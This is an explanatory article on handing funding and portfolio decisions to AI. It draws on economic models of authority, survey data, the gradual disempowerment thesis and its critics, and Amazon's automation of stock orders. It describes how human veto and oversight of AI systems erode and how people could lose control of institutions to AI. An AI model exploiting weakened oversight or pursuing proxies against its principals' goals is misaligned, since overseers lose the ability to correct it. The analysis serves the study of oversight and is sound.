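# Delegating Portfolio and Funding Decisions to AI and the Erosion of Organizational Oversight

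## What it means to hand a funding decision to AI

A funding decision is a choice to start, continue, increase, cut or stop spending on a project, grant, product or investment. Companies make such decisions when they set research budgets or order stock, public agencies when they award grants, and investors when they pick start-ups. Until recently people did most of this work, with help from spreadsheets and statistical models. Organizations now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to score proposals, recommend how to split a budget and, in some settings, spend money without a person approving it first. This raises the old question of who controls a decision when one party prepares it and another signs it. It also bears on the newer thesis of gradual disempowerment, which holds that people could lose influence over institutions step by step as AI takes over their part in running them.

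### From proposal to termination

Most funding decisions go through similar steps. Someone writes a proposal. Reviewers or analysts score it against criteria such as expected profit or scientific merit, and the scores produce a ranking. A committee discusses the ranking, often only the top of it, and chooses which proposals to fund. The finance department releases the money, sometimes in instalments. Later, someone reviews progress, and the organization continues the project, changes its budget or ends it.

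In practice, firms skip steps when they approve funding. Deloitte's *Finance Trends* surveyed 1,434 finance leaders in spring 2026, all at companies with revenues of at least $1 billion, about how they usually approve large investments in AI and other technology. Some 27% rely mainly on staged funding, with money for a pilot first and more if the pilot meets its goals, and 25% require a formal business case with a quantified return. Another 23% said that executive or board mandates drive most of these investments, with no process to measure success. Any fair judgment of AI in funding has to compare it with this sort of practice rather than with an ideal committee.

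AI can be used at every step of a funding decision. A language model can draft a proposal or summarize it for reviewers, a forecasting model can estimate the resulting sales, and monitoring software can flag a project for termination. The consulting firm BCG promotes "decision agents" for executive committees and sells one itself. These are AI agents, meaning AI systems that take a series of actions toward a goal. A decision agent gathers data from several departments, prepares a preliminary memo for the meeting, recalculates as executives change their assumptions, and makes a recommendation. BCG lists allocating investment across a portfolio as one use. Its own survey of some 2,400 executives suggests that demand is still modest, since fewer than a fifth of leaders ranked decision making among their top priorities for AI investment.

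How much an organization has delegated depends less on the step than on what happens when no person acts.

| Degree of delegation | What the AI system does | If no person acts |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying inputs | Produces a figure or summary, such as a sales forecast | No decision follows |
| Recommending | Proposes which projects to fund, cut or stop | No decision follows |
| Deciding unless stopped | Starts the spending or the cut, which a person can halt | The AI system's choice stands |
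| Deciding alone | Commits or withholds the money, with no point at which a person can halt it | The AI system's choice stands |

The same software and interface can be used to recommend decisions in one firm and to make them unless a manager intervenes in another. The only difference is what happens if the manager does nothing. A single process can also combine degrees of delegation. For example, a funder may let an AI system reject the weakest applications outright and ask a committee to choose among the rest. The system then makes recommendations to the committee but decides alone on the applications it screens out.

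### Who decides and who signs

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of authority. Formal authority is the right to decide under an organization's rules or the law. Real authority is effective control over the decision, and it often lies with whoever has the information.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate face several projects that look alike until someone investigates. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability p and the subordinate with probability q, and each can raise the odds by working harder. If the superior knows, she picks her favourite project. If only the subordinate knows, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because a blind choice of her own could turn out much worse. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, and in their model it is sensible for her. The subordinate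 therefore holds real authority in a share (1 − p)q of cases. With p at 0.1 and q at 0.9, he determines 81% of the decisions, although she has the right to overrule any of them.

Whether this hurts her depends on a third quantity, which Aghion and Tirole call congruence (α): the share of the best attainable profit B that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite project. Her expected profit, before subtracting the cost of her own investigation, is pB + (1 − p)qαB. She loses rather little when real authority passes to a subordinate who shares her aims. With the same p and q, she expects about 75% of B if α is 0.8 and about 34% if α is 0.3.

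Several ordinary features of organizations lower p. A superior with too many projects to oversee learns less about each. Urgency has the same effect because checking delays the returns, and she may approve a product with a short life without looking at all. When several owners split the gains, each has less reason to investigate, and in many versions of the model the group as a whole ends up knowing less. The more often the subordinate proposes something acceptable, the less the superior gains by looking for herself.

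Aghion and Tirole argued that subordinates work harder at finding good projects when they expect little interference. For that reason, the best-run firm in their model always hires more subordinates than would be profitable if their effort stayed the same. This argument does not apply to AI systems, which do not search less diligently because people overruled them. An organization that stops checking an AI system saves managers' time but does not gain initiative.

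People who work beside an AI system respond to it, and *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models that response. An owner must give the final say either to an employee or to an AI system. The system finds the owner's best project with probability r, at no extra cost. The employee learns what the projects are worth only by making an effort. In the simplest version of the model, the employee's chance of learning this is 1 − r if the AI system has the final say and 1 − βr if the employee has it. Here β is the share of his own best outcome that the employee still gets when the system's choice goes through.

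If r is 0.8 and β is 0.5, the employee knows the answer 60% of the time when he holds the authority and 20% of the time when the system does. If the system improves and r rises to 0.9, those figures drop to 55% and 10%. A better system therefore leaves its human backup less prepared for the case in which it fails, a danger Athey and colleagues describe as people who "fall asleep at the wheel."

A better AI can even leave the owner worse off. In a simple version of the model, the employee and owner want exactly the same thing, and without AI the employee makes a full effort and always finds the best project. If the owner adds a system that succeeds half the time, the employee's effort falls by half. Both then fail together in a quarter of cases, which reduces expected profit by a quarter. Athey and colleagues use such results to identify four kinds of AI that an owner might want. "Replacement"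 AI is good enough to hold decision authority, while "augmentation" AI advises a person who keeps that authority. "Unreliable" AI holds the authority but performs below what is technically possible, so that people stay alert. "Antagonistic" AI recommends things the employee dislikes, so that he does his own research. A firm seems unlikely to choose either of the last two deliberately. The paper is purely theoretical, and field experiments have begun to measure how strongly real reviewers react to AI advice.

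The basic version of this model assumes that an AI system that finds the answer picks the project the owner wants, and this assumption matters a good deal for funding. Aghion and Tirole's subordinate, by contrast, has his own tastes and career. A real AI system has no career, but it pursues whatever measure its designers gave it, and α then describes how well that measure fits the organization's goal. Athey and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to give an AI the "correct" objective, and in an extension they let the system err toward worse projects. People may also delegate too much. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb used a related model and found that people will hand some decisions to machines even where human input would have improved them.

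### When a veto counts

Organizations can respond to worries about delegating funding decisions to AI by pointing to a person who can reject the AI's decisions. This authority is easy to write into a policy, but the veto is meaningful only if that person has the information, time and standing to use it, and if the refusal takes effect.

The first is independent information. A reviewer who sees only the system's score and its summary of the proposal cannot notice what the summary left out. When a sales department and a factory bring conflicting figures to a meeting, the committee has a way to catch an error. BCG presents it as an advantage of decision agents that executives share one baseline and stop arguing over whose numbers are right. Some of those arguments surely waste time, but a committee with a single source loses this way of catching errors unless someone can still check that source.

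Time is the easiest test to quantify. Suppose a funder receives 1,200 proposals, an AI system ranks them, and a committee meets for four hours to approve the ranking. That leaves 12 seconds for each proposal, while spending 15 minutes on each would take 300 hours. If ten members divided the list, each proposal would get two minutes from one person. If the committee read only the top 60, it could spend four minutes on each, but it would formally reject the other 1,140 applicants without anyone having looked at their work.

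The third test is whether a manager can reject a recommendation without penalty. A manager who follows a bad recommendation can shift some of the blame to the system and to whoever bought it, but one who rejects a recommendation and turns out to be wrong takes the blame alone. If the firm also counts overrides against its staff, or requires written justification only for refusals, a reasonable employee will soon stop refusing in doubtful cases, where a second opinion is most useful.

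Finally, the refusal has to change what happens to the money. Aghion and Tirole's account of "contingent delegation", in which a subordinate acts without approval and the superior can stop him later at a cost, shows how this can fail even when the superior is well informed. Suppose an AI system has placed an order that costs $40,000 to cancel. A manager who finds a use for the money worth $30,000 more will rightly let the order stand, leaving no record that she disagreed. As cancelling becomes more expensive over time, larger mistakes will also be left in place.

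The override rate, the share of AI recommendations or actions that people change, is weak evidence by itself. A rate of 2% could mean that the system is excellent, that nobody checks it, or that staff have learned not to bother overriding it. Aghion and Tirole proposed counting how often superiors overrule subordinates as one measure of real authority, but noted that subordinates don't make proposals they expect to be refused. Similarly, an AI system trained on a committee's past approvals could propose what the committee tends to accept, in which case a low override rate would reflect the committee's influence. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the reviewers saw, how long they had, and what happened after earlier refusals.

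### What the system pursues

A proxy metric is a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure, such as recorded sales for the effect of advertising. Every ranking by formula needs one, and anything the formula omits has no effect on the ranking. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows that rewarding one task draws effort away from others because a person's attention is limited. Its leading example is a plan to pay teachers by their students' test scores, which critics expected to crowd out curiosity, creative thinking and skill in speaking and writing. A factory worker on piece rates likewise turns out more goods and neglects the machine. The harder it is to measure the competing tasks, the weaker the incentive on the measured one should be, and in some cases a fixed wage works better than any bonus. The paper also finds that an employer does best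 to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A funder could likewise let a formula rank projects with quick, countable returns and have people allocate a separate budget for the others.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people or machines optimize decisions for it. Part of the effect occurs even when everyone behaves well. Suppose that scores equal true quality plus random error, that both follow a bell curve, and that the errors vary as much as quality does. A proposal that scores ten points above average is then expected to be only five points better than average, and the top of a long ranking contains an unusual number of proposals that were overrated by chance. The rest of the effect comes from applicants and managers, who learn what raises a score and supply more of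 it.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. It differs from the drop in effort that Athey and colleagues describe. Their employee puts in less effort when checking brings him little benefit, whereas a biased reviewer trusts the machine more than its track record justifies. Better incentives may get the first kind of reviewer to check more, while the second may need to form an opinion before seeing the machine's. An organization can't tell the two apart from its files, which show the same approvals in both cases.

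### How far firms delegate

Most surveys relevant to delegation ask about AI or AI agents in general and do not separate funding decisions from tasks such as customer service and invoice processing. In Bain & Company's 2026 survey of 951 companies, only 7% ran fully autonomous agents in production. The most common arrangement, at 38%, required human approval, and another 32% let agents work within limits and escalate cases they could not handle confidently. Most of the companies had no clear owner for AI governance.

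Deloitte's survey measured comfort rather than practice. About 77% of its finance leaders were comfortable with agents making some form of autonomous decision, beyond recommendations, but only 14% were comfortable with fully autonomous agents for more critical decisions. Constellation Research's *CFOs taking on more AI oversight, says Deloitte* (2026) adds that 55% want some human oversight before they would be comfortable deploying agents in finance. Bain and Deloitte both sell AI consulting, so they have an interest in how executives see the gap between ambition and practice.

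Survey figures on agent autonomy depend heavily on wording. According to CIO Dive, the nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance reported in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed AI agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents some autonomy. These figures are compatible with Bain's 7% because Bain's figure refers to fully autonomous agents and the two surveys covered different firms.

Official surveys have broader samples but cover delegation in less detail. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used a US Census Bureau survey with about 117,000 responses and a response rate of around 10%. About 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, and 45% of those firms, or about 8% of all firms, applied it to strategy and business development. This is the closest category to funding decisions, though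 it would also include a manager who asks a chatbot to tidy up a business plan. Two thirds of the firms using AI said that it only assisted with tasks and replaced none.

Even the share of firms that use AI is uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared the Census figure of 18% with a figure of 78% from another business survey, which weights firms by number of employees. Weighting explains only part of the gap, since *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives an employment-weighted figure of 32%. In the European Union, about 20% of enterprises with at least 10 employees used AI in 2025, according to Eurostat figures reported in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Eurostat's definitions, reproduced in EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*, put software that automates workflows in the same category as software that assists in decision making,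 so the category doesn't show how much firms delegate to AI.

The most useful official evidence comes from British finance. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making and 2% involved fully autonomous decisions. The firms rated 16% of uses as highly material to their business. Of the firms using AI, 84% had named an accountable person, but 46% of those using or planning to use AI reported only a partial understanding of the technology, largely because they had bought it from others. An accountable person in such a firm has formal authority but may well fail the test of independent information. The survey predates the spread of AI agents. The regulators' 2026 survey covers agents, and its results are due by the end of the year, according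 to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026).

Managers elsewhere report similarly mixed experiences. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* draws on responses from more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. It covers software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers, and some of that software uses no AI. Of the managers who use such tools, 60% thought their own decisions had improved. But 28% saw unclear accountability when a decision goes wrong, and 27% could not follow the software's logic, so managers can evidently be satisfied with a tool they understand poorly.

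None of these surveys sorts decisions by the money at stake. *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (Sebastian, Weill and colleagues, 2026) draws on 30 interviews at nine companies to offer a guide to where delegation is likely to go furthest. It comes from a research center at MIT that is funded by member companies. The paper sorts decisions by ambiguity and the cost of error. AI makes clear, low-risk decisions while a person monitors the pattern, and executives make ambiguous and costly ones using analysis and options from AI. Under this scheme, a board would still choose research projects, while AI would reorder printer paper. But a firm that classifies its purchases one at a time will find each of them routine, even when their total exceeds anything its board approves.

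## The gradual disempowerment argument and what it predicts for firms

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small decisions to let AI do work that people used to do. This could happen without any AI system seeking power or deceiving anyone, if companies, governments and individuals keep choosing what serves them best at the time.

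### The argument step by step

The argument starts with two reasons why large institutions serve people fairly well today. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. They also need people as workers and customers. By Kulveit and colleagues' figures, pay for work has taken about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. An economy like that has to keep its workers and customers alive and reasonably content, whether or not anyone demands it.

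Kulveit and colleagues consider this dependence the more important safeguard, and easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. The nearest comparison is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar revenue rather than taxes. It needs less from its citizens and tends to be less responsive to them. A state that drew most of its revenue from AI companies might likewise have less reason to fund schools or extend rights. Automated weapons could similarly reduce a state's dependence on soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders when the weapons may not.

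Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex work. AI could eventually replace human thinking in nearly all tasks, and institutions would then lose the need for people that has kept them responsive to human interests. This is the argument's most speculative premise, and much of the rest depends on it.

Competition then rewards firms that delegate to AI. A firm that insists on strict human oversight will decide more slowly than a rival that lets AI systems choose investments and suppliers, and investors will prefer the rival. Copying an AI system takes only computing power, while training a human expert takes years. Employers also pay taxes on human workers and follow safety rules for them, and few equivalent obligations apply to AI. Where a market already rewards something harmful, AI systems may pursue that reward more effectively than people did.

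Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state, companies and public opinion can't be relied on to restrain one another, because influence between them can do harm as easily as good. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to sway policy and public attitudes. Remedies can also move the problem from one system to another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, people come to rely on the state for money even though it no longer depends on them.

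In the most extreme outcome of gradual disempowerment, people cannot afford food or land. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome, "relative disempowerment", in which people may grow richer while deciding less and less. Strong growth would hide this loss of influence. High profits at a firm that has delegated its budget to AI are therefore no evidence against the thesis, which is hard to test from outside the firm for that reason.

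### What critics dispute

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario has society sliding toward catastrophe without serious opposition. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. He calls this technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own logic and society adapts to it. People also act on what they expect to happen. Customers who believe a bank is about to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money, even if its accounts are sound. Similarly, fear of AI could set off major social conflict before the technology has done most of what people fear.

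Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of Jedlička's objection. They argued that people might not notice the process and coordinate to stop it, because companies that profit from automation can spend those profits on influencing policy and opinion. They do not treat the outcome as inevitable, and their proposals include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI revenue. However, they expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, since firms gain by evading them and countries gain by not adopting them. Jedlička's objection seems strongest where people can see what they are losing and organize, as dismissed workers can, and weaker for an investment committee whose opinion counts for slightly less each year.

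Another criticism concerns pace. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of social transformation will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. Regulation, professional norms and inertia all slow adoption. Even if AI speeds up drug discovery, for instance, clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions so that society gets the benefits of AI and can withstand its harms. They criticize people who treat existing institutions as fixed, and they don't want to keep bottlenecks for their own sake.

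They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. Choosing a research portfolio is similarly open-ended, since a company may need ten years to learn whether it chose well. If AI is weaker at such work, firms that delegate it gain less and their rivals feel less pressure to follow.

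The position builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that groups AI with electricity and the internet. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on an online forum, argues that the essay plays down the changes superintelligent AI may bring. A simpler answer is that gradual disempowerment requires no sudden jump in capabilities, so slow adoption would delay it but not rule it out.

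The main disagreement is about whether bottlenecks such as a regulator's approval or a manager's signature will survive competition. These checks slow firms down, but they are also how people keep control. If they last, disempowerment stalls. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to drop them wherever doing so is profitable. Evidence on whether companies that keep human review lose business to those that drop it would do much to settle this. Bain's finding that only 7% of companies run fully autonomous agents is consistent with the checks lasting, but a single survey cannot show a trend.

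Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that permanent disempowerment requires three steps, each needing its own evidence: authority passes to AI systems, people's ability to influence outcomes then shrinks, and realistic ways of winning it back disappear. Delegation alone is weak evidence of disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A case study can show whether a company has lost these safeguards, but not that humanity has.

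### Predictions for a single firm

Kulveit and colleagues write mainly about whole economies, but their premises have fairly specific consequences for a company that lets AI guide its spending.

Overrides should become rarer and more expensive. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 budget recommendations a month and a firm spends $200 reviewing each one, for a total of $200,000. If 5% of the recommendations are bad, each bad one costs $6,000, and reviewers catch them all, the reviews save $300,000, which is more than they cost. If the system improves and only 2% are bad, the reviews save just $120,000, so it makes sense for the firm to stop them.

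The skill needed to judge the system's work should then fade. One cause is what Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment," in which firms and workers stop investing in abilities they expect AI to take over, before it does. In the example, the old reviewers move on, and their successors, who have never built a budget themselves, would catch only half of the bad recommendations. If the market then changed and the error rate climbed back to 5%, reviewing would save $150,000 but still cost $200,000. The firm wouldn't resume it, although the same error rate once justified the expense. It may not even learn that the rate has risen, because nobody is checking the recommendations.

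This is also why delegation is likely to be hard to reverse. A firm that wants people to make these decisions again has to rehire and retrain them, a cost its rivals avoid. Buying a second AI system to check the first may be cheaper. Kulveit and colleagues foresee something similar in government, where human review of AI decisions may come to rely on more AI.

A firm's goals should drift toward whatever it measures. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, this can happen while every AI system does exactly what its instructions require. A system may rank research projects very well by expected returns within five years, and the firm will still gradually stop funding work that takes ten. Managers used to correct informally for what such rankings leave out, for instance by keeping a project alive because they knew the team was good. Those corrections were overrides, so as overrides disappear, the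 omissions have more effect on what the firm funds.

These predictions would be wrong if firms delegated heavily for years and could still return decisions to people without much difficulty, or if firms with strict human review did as well as those without it.

### Other explanations for the same signs

A firm may override its AI system less often because it is delegating to a better tool, just as people stopped checking calculators because calculators are right. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, separates deference from disempowerment and does not treat deference as a problem in itself. If the system is simply better, overrides should fall only as fast as its errors do. A firm can check this by having reviewers judge a random sample of cases without seeing the system's recommendation, and later comparing results. If the reviewers do better on some kinds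 of project and the firm still follows the system on those projects, the quality of the tool cannot explain the firm's deference.

A trial month without the system would also show how much a firm depends on it, but dependence alone doesn't show that the firm has been disempowered. Few companies could return to paper ledgers, yet nobody thinks accounting software has disempowered them. They can switch suppliers, and they still decide what the accounts are for. Better evidence would be whether a firm can replace its AI system or change the system's aims, and whether it has ever narrowed the system's authority after a bad result.

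When a chief executive replaces an investment committee with an AI system whose goals she sets, the committee loses influence and she gains it. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the existing debate often focuses on power concentrating in a small group of people, and they add the possibility that much of it passes to AI systems. Interviews with the committee would not distinguish these cases, because its members would describe the same loss in both. It is more useful to find out who can change the system's goals, and whether spending then moves as that person intended. If it does, power has moved to that person, who could be the executive or, if the vendor controls the settings, someone at the vendor. If nobody can redirect the spending, or tell whether they have, the case looks more like disempowerment. A transfer of power to the executive can also turn into disempowerment if she later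 finds that she can't evaluate the system either.

A company may announce that AI runs its portfolio while the same people decide as before. Evidence of real delegation would be a record of projects that the system stopped but the responsible managers would have funded, or of money that went out without anyone acting. If the AI only ever confirms what the committee had already chosen, the firm has delegated nothing. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) notes a parallel in environmental and social reporting, where research finds that companies may disclose strategically instead of changing what they do. Public statements can also understate delegation, since a firm that delegates a great deal may not want its competitors to know.

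### Attempts to measure disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking several economic indicators: AI's share of GDP, separate from labor and capital; the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make; and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision. The surveys of corporate AI use described earlier measure none of these. The share of decisions is hard to define, because a committee that approves everything keeps formal authority over choices the system effectively makes. Unsupervised spending looks more practical to track, since a firm could work out from its payment records how much money left without anyone's approval.

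*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that gradual disempowerment lacks a clear definition, even within the narrower field of military AI, and calls for a formal framework to provide one. It suggests that studies that follow the same systems over time might eventually detect the process before its worst effects occur.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a formal definition for one person who takes advice from an AI system. The index is

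Dis = V(alone) − E[V(advised)],

where V(alone) is what the person could have achieved at the outset with no adviser, and E[V(advised)] is what they can expect given how they actually respond to the advice. Both terms use the person's original goals as the yardstick. Applied to a firm, a committee that could expect $10 million alone and $8 million with the system would score 2. With an expected $13 million it would score −3. In the model, a person's ability to fall back on their own choices can shrink while their goals stay the same, and a benevolent adviser earns a credit that offsets the loss. A reassuring total can therefore hide growing dependence for as long as the advice stays good. The index is a theoretical construction, and nobody has yet used it to measure a real organization.

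*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) uses a simulation to estimate how many years institutions have before their decline becomes irreversible, but the estimate depends heavily on a rate of capacity loss that nobody has observed. The paper assumes that institutions lose 8% of their capacity a year, plus another 9% through disuse, based on research into such things as outsourcing and individual skill loss. One of its sources reports that people relying on AI lost 10–15% of their skill a *month*, which would compound to more than 70% a year. The paper also tests values of the first rate from 3% to 15%. At 3% a year, an institution would take about 23 years to lose half its capacity, and at 15% just over four.

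*Who's in Charge?* comes closer to measurement because it examines real use of AI assistants. According to *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), which builds on its categories, the study looks for distortion in users' beliefs about reality, value judgments and actions. It treats reliance, emotional attachment and seeing the AI as an authority as amplifying factors. *Who's in Charge?* also suggests a link to organizations, since people will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with autonomous AI agents. If such teams win business while their output drifts from what their human members value, important work could escape human control even though people still nominally do it. But the study examines how individuals use an assistant, and a budget committee may behave differently.

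*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. It was a Delphi study, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. The experts assessed 24 risks over the next five years, including loss of human agency, which the study defines to include people delegating key decisions to AI. Although 127 of the experts claimed expertise in that risk, it did not rank among the five most severe, while concentration of power among those who control AI did. The experts gave concentration of power an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, or 11% if governments and companies take cost-effective precautions. Catastrophic harm means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

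This ranking appears to favor a transfer of power between people over a loss of power to AI, but the method may have tilted it that way. A five-year horizon suits sudden harms better than slow ones, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their severity scale may be easier to apply to security threats than to gradual social change. Overreliance on AI, a related risk, came 20th for severity but eighth when the experts chose their top concerns. The panel may also have been more worried than experts in general, since some participants put themselves forward. The percentages summarize the experts' beliefs, not observed frequencies.

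Companies rarely mention loss of human agency as a risk of AI. For *Unmitigated?*, Saeri and colleagues searched 539 public documents from 200 companies: the world's 100 largest by market value and a random 100 from the next 900. Only four of the top 100 acknowledged this risk, all of them in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications. None of the 100 smaller companies did, which gives a weighted estimate of 0.4% for the largest 1,000. By comparison, 41% of the top 100 acknowledged discrimination by AI. No company in either group acknowledged concentration of power.

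A company may recognize a risk without publishing anything about it, so these figures are weak evidence about what happens inside firms. The sample also omits unlisted AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Of the top 100 companies, 71 reported some measures against AI risks, but they seldom explained which risk a measure was for. Outsiders therefore usually can't tell whether any of those measures protects managers' ability to overrule an AI system.

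## How Amazon automated buying and discouraged overrides

Amazon's retail business began handing its stock orders to software in the 2010s, and former employees have told reporters that managers gradually stopped overruling it. The program, which became known as "Hands off the Wheel," took over forecasting, ordering, pricing and part of the negotiation with suppliers from employees called vendor managers.

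### Why a stock order is a funding decision

TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from Alex Kantrowitz's book *Always Day One*, describes how Amazon's vendor managers used to order products. A manager who dealt with the detergent brand Tide worked out how much detergent each warehouse needed, when it had to arrive and what Amazon should pay, then negotiated with the brand and placed the order.

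Each such order commits Amazon's money before any customer has bought anything. If a manager orders 5,000 handbags at $40 each, Amazon has $200,000 less to spend on anything else. Ordering too few loses sales, and ordering too many leads to a clearance sale, according to *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago*, a June 2018 Bloomberg story that ran in the Los Angeles Times. Amazon carries this risk only for goods it buys and resells, while outside merchants carry it for the products they list on Amazon's marketplace.

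The textbook way to score an order puts a price on both mistakes. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, describe ordering software at the Chinese retailer Alibaba and give the standard formula for a day's loss:

loss = b × (unmet demand) + h × (leftover stock),

where b is the cost of each missed sale and h the cost of each unsold unit. Suppose that b is $6, h is $2 and the shop has 100 units. If customers want 130, the loss is $180. If they want 70, it is $60.

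Instead of using this formula, Alibaba trains and judges its software on a weighted mix of the share of days on which a product sells out and the average time a unit sits in the warehouse. It uses these proxies because b and h are hard to estimate and nobody can count the customers who would have bought a sold-out product. Whoever sets the weights influences how much of the company's money is tied up in stock. By October 2025, this software handled replenishment for everything Alibaba itself sold on Tmall, its main shopping site for brands, covering more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. Reporters have written much less about what Amazon's software was designed to maximize than about how well it forecast.

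### How the override weakened

Kantrowitz traces the program to 2012, when Amazon's senior leaders began to ask whether people needed to do this work. Ralf Herbrich, who joined that November as director of machine learning, made it one of his first projects. Staff called it Project Yoda. Standard methods worked for perhaps 1,000 products that sold in large numbers but failed for those that sold only occasionally, and Amazon had 20 million products to cover. Herbrich's team, which at times had more than 100 scientists, tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with those of Amazon's human buyers.

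Once the forecasts were good enough, Amazon built them into vendor managers' tools. The managers used the software's recommendations but still made the decisions. In 2015 the company renamed the program Hands off the Wheel and reversed the default, so the software's order went ahead unless someone intervened. Senior executives set high targets for the share of retail employees' actions that should be fully automated.

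Current and former employees told Bloomberg that managers could at first easily change the software's orders. As the forecasts proved accurate, the company increasingly discouraged changes and required managers to justify any they made. The push to automate then made managers reluctant to change orders at all. Some changes also needed approval from a category manager, whom Kantrowitz likens to the chief executive of a product line. Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016, told him that she used to spend much of her time before a big holiday thinking about what to order, and that management gradually took this work away.

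In Bloomberg's example of the early stage, a brand tells Amazon about a coming marketing campaign. The forecast doesn't account for the campaign, so the manager who hears about it has good reason to order more. Suppose the software orders 1,000 units and she expects the campaign to raise demand to 1,800, with the same costs of $6 for a missed sale and $2 for an unsold unit. If she leaves the order unchanged and the campaign works, the missed sales cost Amazon $4,800. If she adds 800 units and the campaign has no effect, the unsold units cost $1,600. Raising the order therefore pays if the campaign has more than a one-in-four chance of working.

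If the company asks for a written justification that takes $800 worth of staff time to write and read, the campaign then needs a 37.5% chance of working, which many campaigns would still meet. For a product that sells a tenth as much, however, the extra order could save at most $480, so the paperwork isn't worth it even if the manager is certain. A rule like this eliminates small corrections. Amazon may have thought losing them was worthwhile to deter bad guesses, and for any single product it probably is. But over millions of slow-selling products, small uncorrected errors could add up to a good deal of money.

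A retailer can avoid much of this problem by letting managers enter what they know as data. Alibaba's software takes upcoming promotions as an input, along with seasonal patterns and social media trends, so a manager who records a campaign can change the order without overriding the software. This works only if the software has a field for what the manager knows and gives it enough weight.

### Evidence that the software was better

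Several people who had worked at Amazon thought the software deserved its authority. "It's a better model," Kwon told Bloomberg. Neil Ackerman, a former Amazon executive, said the algorithms were always smarter than any human, and he told Kantrowitz that human buyers usually order the wrong amount. Vendor managers were also glad to be rid of tedious work such as maintaining inventory spreadsheets. These people knew the work, and Kwon had lost part of her own job to the software, so their opinions deserve some weight. But they are general impressions, and neither Kwon nor Ackerman gave figures.

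Amazon credits deep learning, a technique based on large neural networks, with a 15-fold improvement in forecasting accuracy within two years of its introduction about a decade ago. The company's system now forecasts demand for more than 400 million products a day. The 15-fold figure compares the system with Amazon's own earlier forecasts, so it does not measure how well a buyer with access to a forecast would have done.

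In *Deep Inventory Management* (2022), Amazon researchers Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues trained the company's ordering software in a simulator built from historical data. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out many decisions and adjusts itself to earn a higher numerical reward. The trained software did better than standard ordering formulas, both in simulation and in real use.

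*Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023) gives more detail about trials of the same method at an unnamed "large e-retailer," which lasted several months and covered thousands of products. The existing system used a simpler rule, ordering enough to bring stock up to a target level. In two trials, one version of the new software raised the reward by 3.5% and 2.7%. Another version, which modelled the arrival of deliveries differently, produced no clear change in its trial.

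The effects on stock were larger. The version with no clear gain in reward cut inventory by about 15%, while the other version increased it by about 11% in one trial and 3% in the other. Choosing between two versions of a program can therefore change how much money a retailer ties up in goods by more than most individual buyers could. Scientists and the executives they report to make that choice.

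None of these trials compared the software directly with human buyers. Herbrich's simulations of past orders came closest, but like all such tests they relied on records of what customers bought from the stock that buyers had chosen, so demand for sold-out products had to be estimated. The software could also be much better on average and still do worse on the orders that managers most wanted to change, such as those before a campaign. Amazon could have checked this by comparing both the software's quantity and the manager's with later sales for every order that a manager had changed, but it has not published such a comparison.

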